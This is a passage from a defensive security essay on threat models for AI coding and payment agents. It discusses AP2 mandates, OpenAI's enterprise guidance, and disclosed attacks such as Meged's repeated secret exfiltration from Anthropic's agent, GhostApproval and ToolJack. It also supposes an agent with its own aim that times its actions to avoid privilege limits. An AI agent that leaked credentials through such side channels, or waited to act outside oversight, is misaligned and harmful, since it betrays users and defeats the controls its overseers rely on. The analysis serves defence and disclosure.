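All three exclusions concern the developer. The team already trusts the developer with the cloud key and the repository token, so it can reasonably exclude those cases. Excluding the method is harder to justify, because the consultancy would bear the loss and had no say in the team's design.

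The table has no column for the model provider, which receives the method and the team's code during every review. The team and the consultancy have to trust the provider with both, and the threat model should include that trust as an assumption.

### Adding one adversary at a time

A team that worries only about an erring agent needs few protections. The harness can redact known keys from commands, logs and comments before saving or sending anything. This works fairly well because nobody is disguising the keys. It will miss some keys, but making keys short-lived limits the harm.

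Outsiders can defeat both filters and expiring keys. An outsider whose text the agent reads can get it to encode a key so that it passes a filter, as in Rahman and Kim's experiment, or to request a new key whenever the old one expires. The design therefore needs a broker that keeps keys away from the agent. An outsider could still misuse a key through the broker, so the design also needs to fix where the broker can send requests and limit it to a short list of actions. Approvals can cover actions that no fixed rule can judge.

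Most of these protections also work against an agent with its own aim, since a broker applies the same rules whatever the reason for a request. The exception is any rule that relaxes when no stranger's text is present. David C, for example, would lower an agent's privileges while it reads text from a less trusted party. An agent with its own aim could wait to act until its context held only the developer's files. Its permissions should depend on the task as well as on what it has read, and its activity records should be kept where it cannot edit them.

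If the user is hostile, most of these controls don't protect the consultancy, because the user runs them. The consultancy has to move its method off the machine, or into an enclave whose contents the developer cannot read. Even then, customers can learn about the method from its results, a risk that Skill-as-API leaves out of scope.

Moving the method to the consultancy's server also exposes the team's code to the consultancy, so the team needs to add a row for its code and a column for the consultancy to its threat model.

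### A payment protocol that treats the agent as an attacker

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for purchases that agents make for users. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it requires designers to treat every AI model and agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what someone has authorised. An open mandate sets constraints, such as a maximum amount and permitted payees, and names the agent's signing key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. One kind of mandate covers the checkout and another covers the payment. Several requirements follow from distrusting the agent:

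| Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Someone uses an approved payment for a different purchase | The payment mandate must refer to its own checkout |
| Someone reuses an open mandate to approve a different purchase | The closed mandate must contain a hash of the open one, and the open one must name the agent's key |
| The agent changes a payment or requests one the user did not approve | The merchant's payment processor and the company that supplies the payment credential must both verify the user's signature |
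| Someone steals the payment credential for use elsewhere | The merchant may receive the credential only after verification of the final payment mandate, which ties it to that transaction |

These checks run outside the AI model, so they still work if the model is malicious. Under AP2, an injection may still lead the agent to choose a bad product, but the user's constraints cap the loss, so this counts as a limited harm in the sixteen-cell table.

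AP2's rule on overlapping mandates does not fit its threat model. A malicious agent might use a single open mandate to approve several purchases. Suppose the mandate is for one purchase of up to $100, and the agent signs for two at $80 each. Each purchase passes the amount check, but the user pays $160. AP2 requires the agent not to sign overlapping mandates unless it has receipts showing that the earlier ones were rejected. As written, this duty falls on the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the AI model that designers are supposed to distrust. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent is a potential attacker, that check should be compulsory.

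AP2 can be strict about most other threats because a program can easily compare an amount or a payee with a limit. The consultancy's method is harder to protect this way because an agent can paraphrase it.

### OpenAI's guidance for companies

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for heads of security, proposes three quick measures of an agent's risk, to use alongside a full threat model:

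- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent can read, everything it can do, and everywhere it can send data.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that is still possible after the security controls have done their work.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most serious outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

If the developer ran the agent with network access and no sandbox or approvals, its maximum completed effect could be the deletion of the team's servers. In the sixteen-cell design, the maximum is probably one misleading comment. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's motive, but it is of little use for assessing the risk from secrets the agent has already read. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if it needs approval to send a reply, it has already read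 sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

OpenAI also distinguishes what an agent can do from what someone has asked it to do. Suppose an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and renews it. Nobody authorised a new contract, but the renewal could still pass limits on payees and amounts like those in AP2. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

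Much of the guide fits the design for the developer's laptop. It recommends giving each task its own short-lived credentials and keeping them outside the agent's context, and it warns that a token may keep working after a broker stops issuing new ones. It also advises against relying on an AI reviewer alone to block actions that must never happen automatically. By that standard, Claude Code's auto mode should not be the only protection for the cloud key.

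The guide lists eight classes of attack or failure, but none of them involves the company using the agent trying to copy a vendor's secrets. It covers outside skills only as a danger to the company. A team could follow all of its advice and still leave the consultancy's method exposed to the developer.

OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. This position benefits a company that sells agents, but OpenAI does not put every duty on the customer. A platform that stores credentials has to protect them, and the customer decides how much access to grant.

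### Elad Meged's repeated findings

Users may not learn where a vendor's responsibility ends until a researcher reports a flaw. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a July white paper in which Alex Plaskett argues that the line between intended behaviour and a vulnerability has often been unclear.

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own repositories. The agents ran as automated jobs, with default or recommended settings and nobody present to approve their actions. Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Notes on that talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds against Anthropic's agent:

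1. A check on the text of commands approved one that did more than it appeared to do, and the job's secrets leaked.
2. After Anthropic removed most shell access, Meged found that the agent could still read files outside the project. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, because it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier, but that theft of data would interest it. Meged then combined the file access with a feature that published the agent's output, and the secrets leaked again.
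3. Anthropic closed that output. Meged got a secret out through public download counts on a website that the agent could visit without permission.

Anthropic has since fixed the last flaw too. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it medium severity.

Anthropic's second-round reply was consistent, since the company still counted theft as a vulnerability. But reading the file was one step in a theft. A vendor that excludes one step of an attack relies on its other controls to stop the remaining steps, so it should state exclusions in terms of harm to the user.

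Meged told Help Net Security that each patch closed a specific hole but also showed where to look next. Anthropic paid a bounty for each finding, but Meged thinks paying for one bypass at a time means treating each problem as closed while the underlying exposure remains. Meged preferred Google's response because Google called it an "Update to the Trust Model", which identified the problem as structural.

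Google's advisory, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0. In automated jobs, Google's Gemini CLI used to trust every project folder and load settings from it. Since the April update, someone has to declare a folder trusted before the tool loads its settings. Google also fixed a mode in which the agent ignored detailed limits on permitted commands, and warned that the changes could break existing jobs.

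The update removes a hidden assumption but leaves the decision to each user. Users whose jobs handle only trusted input set a variable to say so, while those whose jobs handle strangers' input should follow Google's hardening advice before setting the same variable. A user rushing to repair a broken job may skip the hardening.

OpenAI split its vulnerable workflow into isolated jobs, so that text written in one stage could not serve as instructions to a more privileged one. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities.

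Other researchers' findings support Meged's charge. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub agent could expose a job's secrets when it processed text from outsiders. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* counts three Anthropic patches between October 2025 and March 2026 for dangerous settings that a project folder could supply, each covering only the reported setting. This is good evidence that patching case by case left related flaws in place. It is weaker evidence for Google's alternative, because Meged praised how Google described the problem, which doesn't show that its new design leaks less.

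### When consent justifies an exclusion

Adversa AI reported a fourth problem with project settings in April 2026, and Anthropic declined to treat it as a vulnerability. When Claude Code first opens a folder, it prompts the user to say whether they trust the folder. Anthropic holds that a user who answers yes has consented to the project's whole configuration, including programs the project starts automatically.

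Adversa AI accepts that boundary but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. An earlier version of the prompt warned about these programs and let users disable them, but the current one doesn't mention them. The researchers found that agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub also started these programs once the user trusted the folder, though Google's prompt listed them by name.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a similar dispute about approval prompts. A malicious project can contain a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, disguised as an ordinary settings file. In Wiz's test, Claude Code's model identified the real target, but the prompt showed the user only the harmless name. Anthropic said this was "outside our current threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the same problem in their products.

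Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before receiving the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

These exclusions are defensible. Users often know more than the vendor about where a project came from, and developers need to run its code. If the vendor promised protection even from folders users had declared trusted, it would have to detect every malicious project.

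The case against relying on consent is that consent requires accurate information and a person to give it. Users cannot make a sensible decision about a file if the prompt names a different one. In automated jobs, nobody sees a prompt, and Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, according to Anthropic's documentation. Consent is therefore a fair basis for an exclusion if a person sees an accurate prompt, but not in an automated job.

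### When the attacker is already on the machine

Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Desktop app by someone who already has a program running in the victim's account. The attacker steals a login token and uses it to impersonate the victim's browser. In one test, the victim had four tabs open, but Claude was shown only two, both fabricated. Claude refused to run the attacker's commands in every variant tested, but it gave the user summaries based on fabricated pages.

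Anthropic acknowledged the quality of the research but said the attack was outside its threat model. Its security team reasoned that anyone with that kind of access can already do at least as much harm by ordinary means. Preamble calls this position reasonable and consistent with industry norms.

The best argument for the exclusion is that an app can't reliably hide a secret from a program that runs under the user's own account. An attacker who can read the app's memory can also record keystrokes and open the user's files. A promise to resist such an attacker would give users false confidence.

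The best argument against the exclusion is that the harm can spread beyond the compromised machine, because the stolen token could control the browser on any other device signed in to the same account. Access to one computer doesn't normally give an attacker that ability, so Anthropic's reasoning doesn't cover the whole attack. Preamble recommends tying each token to one device, which would keep more of the harm within the exclusion.

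The exclusion of local attackers also becomes less clear when the user runs a coding agent. A command that the agent runs outside a sandbox is a program in the user's account, so an outsider who steers the agent might get the necessary access without first breaking into the computer. Preamble did not test this route, but found that any program in the account could obtain the token without special permission. A vendor that excludes local attackers should state whether a steered agent counts as one.

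### Why an agent's scope is hard to fix in advance

Vendors might avoid some of these disputes if they could settle an agent's scope once. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is difficult because users leave many details out of a request and expect the agent to fill them in. For example, an agent asked to summarise one issue on GitLab may find that it depends on another, and summarise both. Most users would welcome this, but a malicious instruction could also send the agent to a second page. The two cases differ in the source of the instruction and how much it changes the task, and an agent often cannot establish the source.

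It is also unclear at which level a program should check the agent's actions. A rule about where a browser agent may click is hard to write, because a click has no fixed meaning and the page may change. A rule that the agent may only "help with the review" is too vague for a program to enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to websites, since these show what a series of clicks will do. ceLLMate relies on the sites' developers to explain what the messages mean. Commands on a laptop are harder to check this way, because a single script can read files, start other programs and send data.

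Security proofs normally rest on a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers in some kinds of encryption. Christodorescu and colleagues find it unclear what the equivalent assumption would be for an AI agent. The design for the developer's laptop avoids this problem for the cloud key by relying on the container and the separate storage instead of the model, but it cannot do the same for the review method.

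### Tests of a sound scope statement

A scope statement should name who bears the risk of each exclusion. AppSec Santa (2026) points out that the remaining risk falls on whoever operates the agent, and asks whether the vendor has put its boundary in writing. According to Anthropic's documentation, users are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, but in auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead. Users cannot review a command they never see, so Anthropic should say who bears the risk when the classifier is wrong.

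AP2 has a similar gap. It limits which purchase details each company receives, but agreements between companies to share those details further are out of scope. The user bears the resulting privacy risk, although AP2 does not state this.

Each guarantee should also be specific enough for a test to prove it false. "No credential enters the container during a review" is specific enough, but "The agent handles credentials responsibly" is not, because people could disagree about whether a leak disproved it. To test the first guarantee, the team could plant a fake key elsewhere on the laptop, tell the agent to find it, and search the container and its outgoing traffic. If the key appeared even once, the guarantee would be false. As in Corvic's experiments, the team should also confirm that the broker can log in to the repository. For a limited harm, the guarantee has to include the limit, such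 as one comment in one repository.

Finally, the statement should list the events that will trigger a revision. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. It warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data. Coding agents' trust prompts don't provide for this kind of review. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treat a user's approval of a folder as covering every later change to it.

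Replacing the harness should also trigger a revision of the threat model. Google moved individual users from Gemini CLI to a new program, Antigravity CLI, on 18 June 2026, less than two months after it changed Gemini CLI's trust rules.

The W3C's guide also recommends covering threats that come from a system's dependencies, such as the software that isolates the container. With those included, the team could write down its exclusions and assumptions as follows:

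| What the design does not protect against | Who bears the risk | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the cloud key or the repository token | The team, and its customers if their data leaks | The developer changes jobs, or either credential gains permissions |
| The developer copies the review method | The consultancy | The consultancy changes its contract or how it delivers the skill |
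| A flaw lets the agent out of the container | The team, and its customers if their data leaks | Someone reports such a flaw, or the team adopts a more capable model |
| The model provider leaks or misuses what it receives | The team and the consultancy | The team changes provider, or the provider changes its terms |

The team can accept the risk to its own credentials, but not the risk to the consultancy's method. It should tell the consultancy about that exclusion before the consultancy delivers the skill as a folder of plain text.
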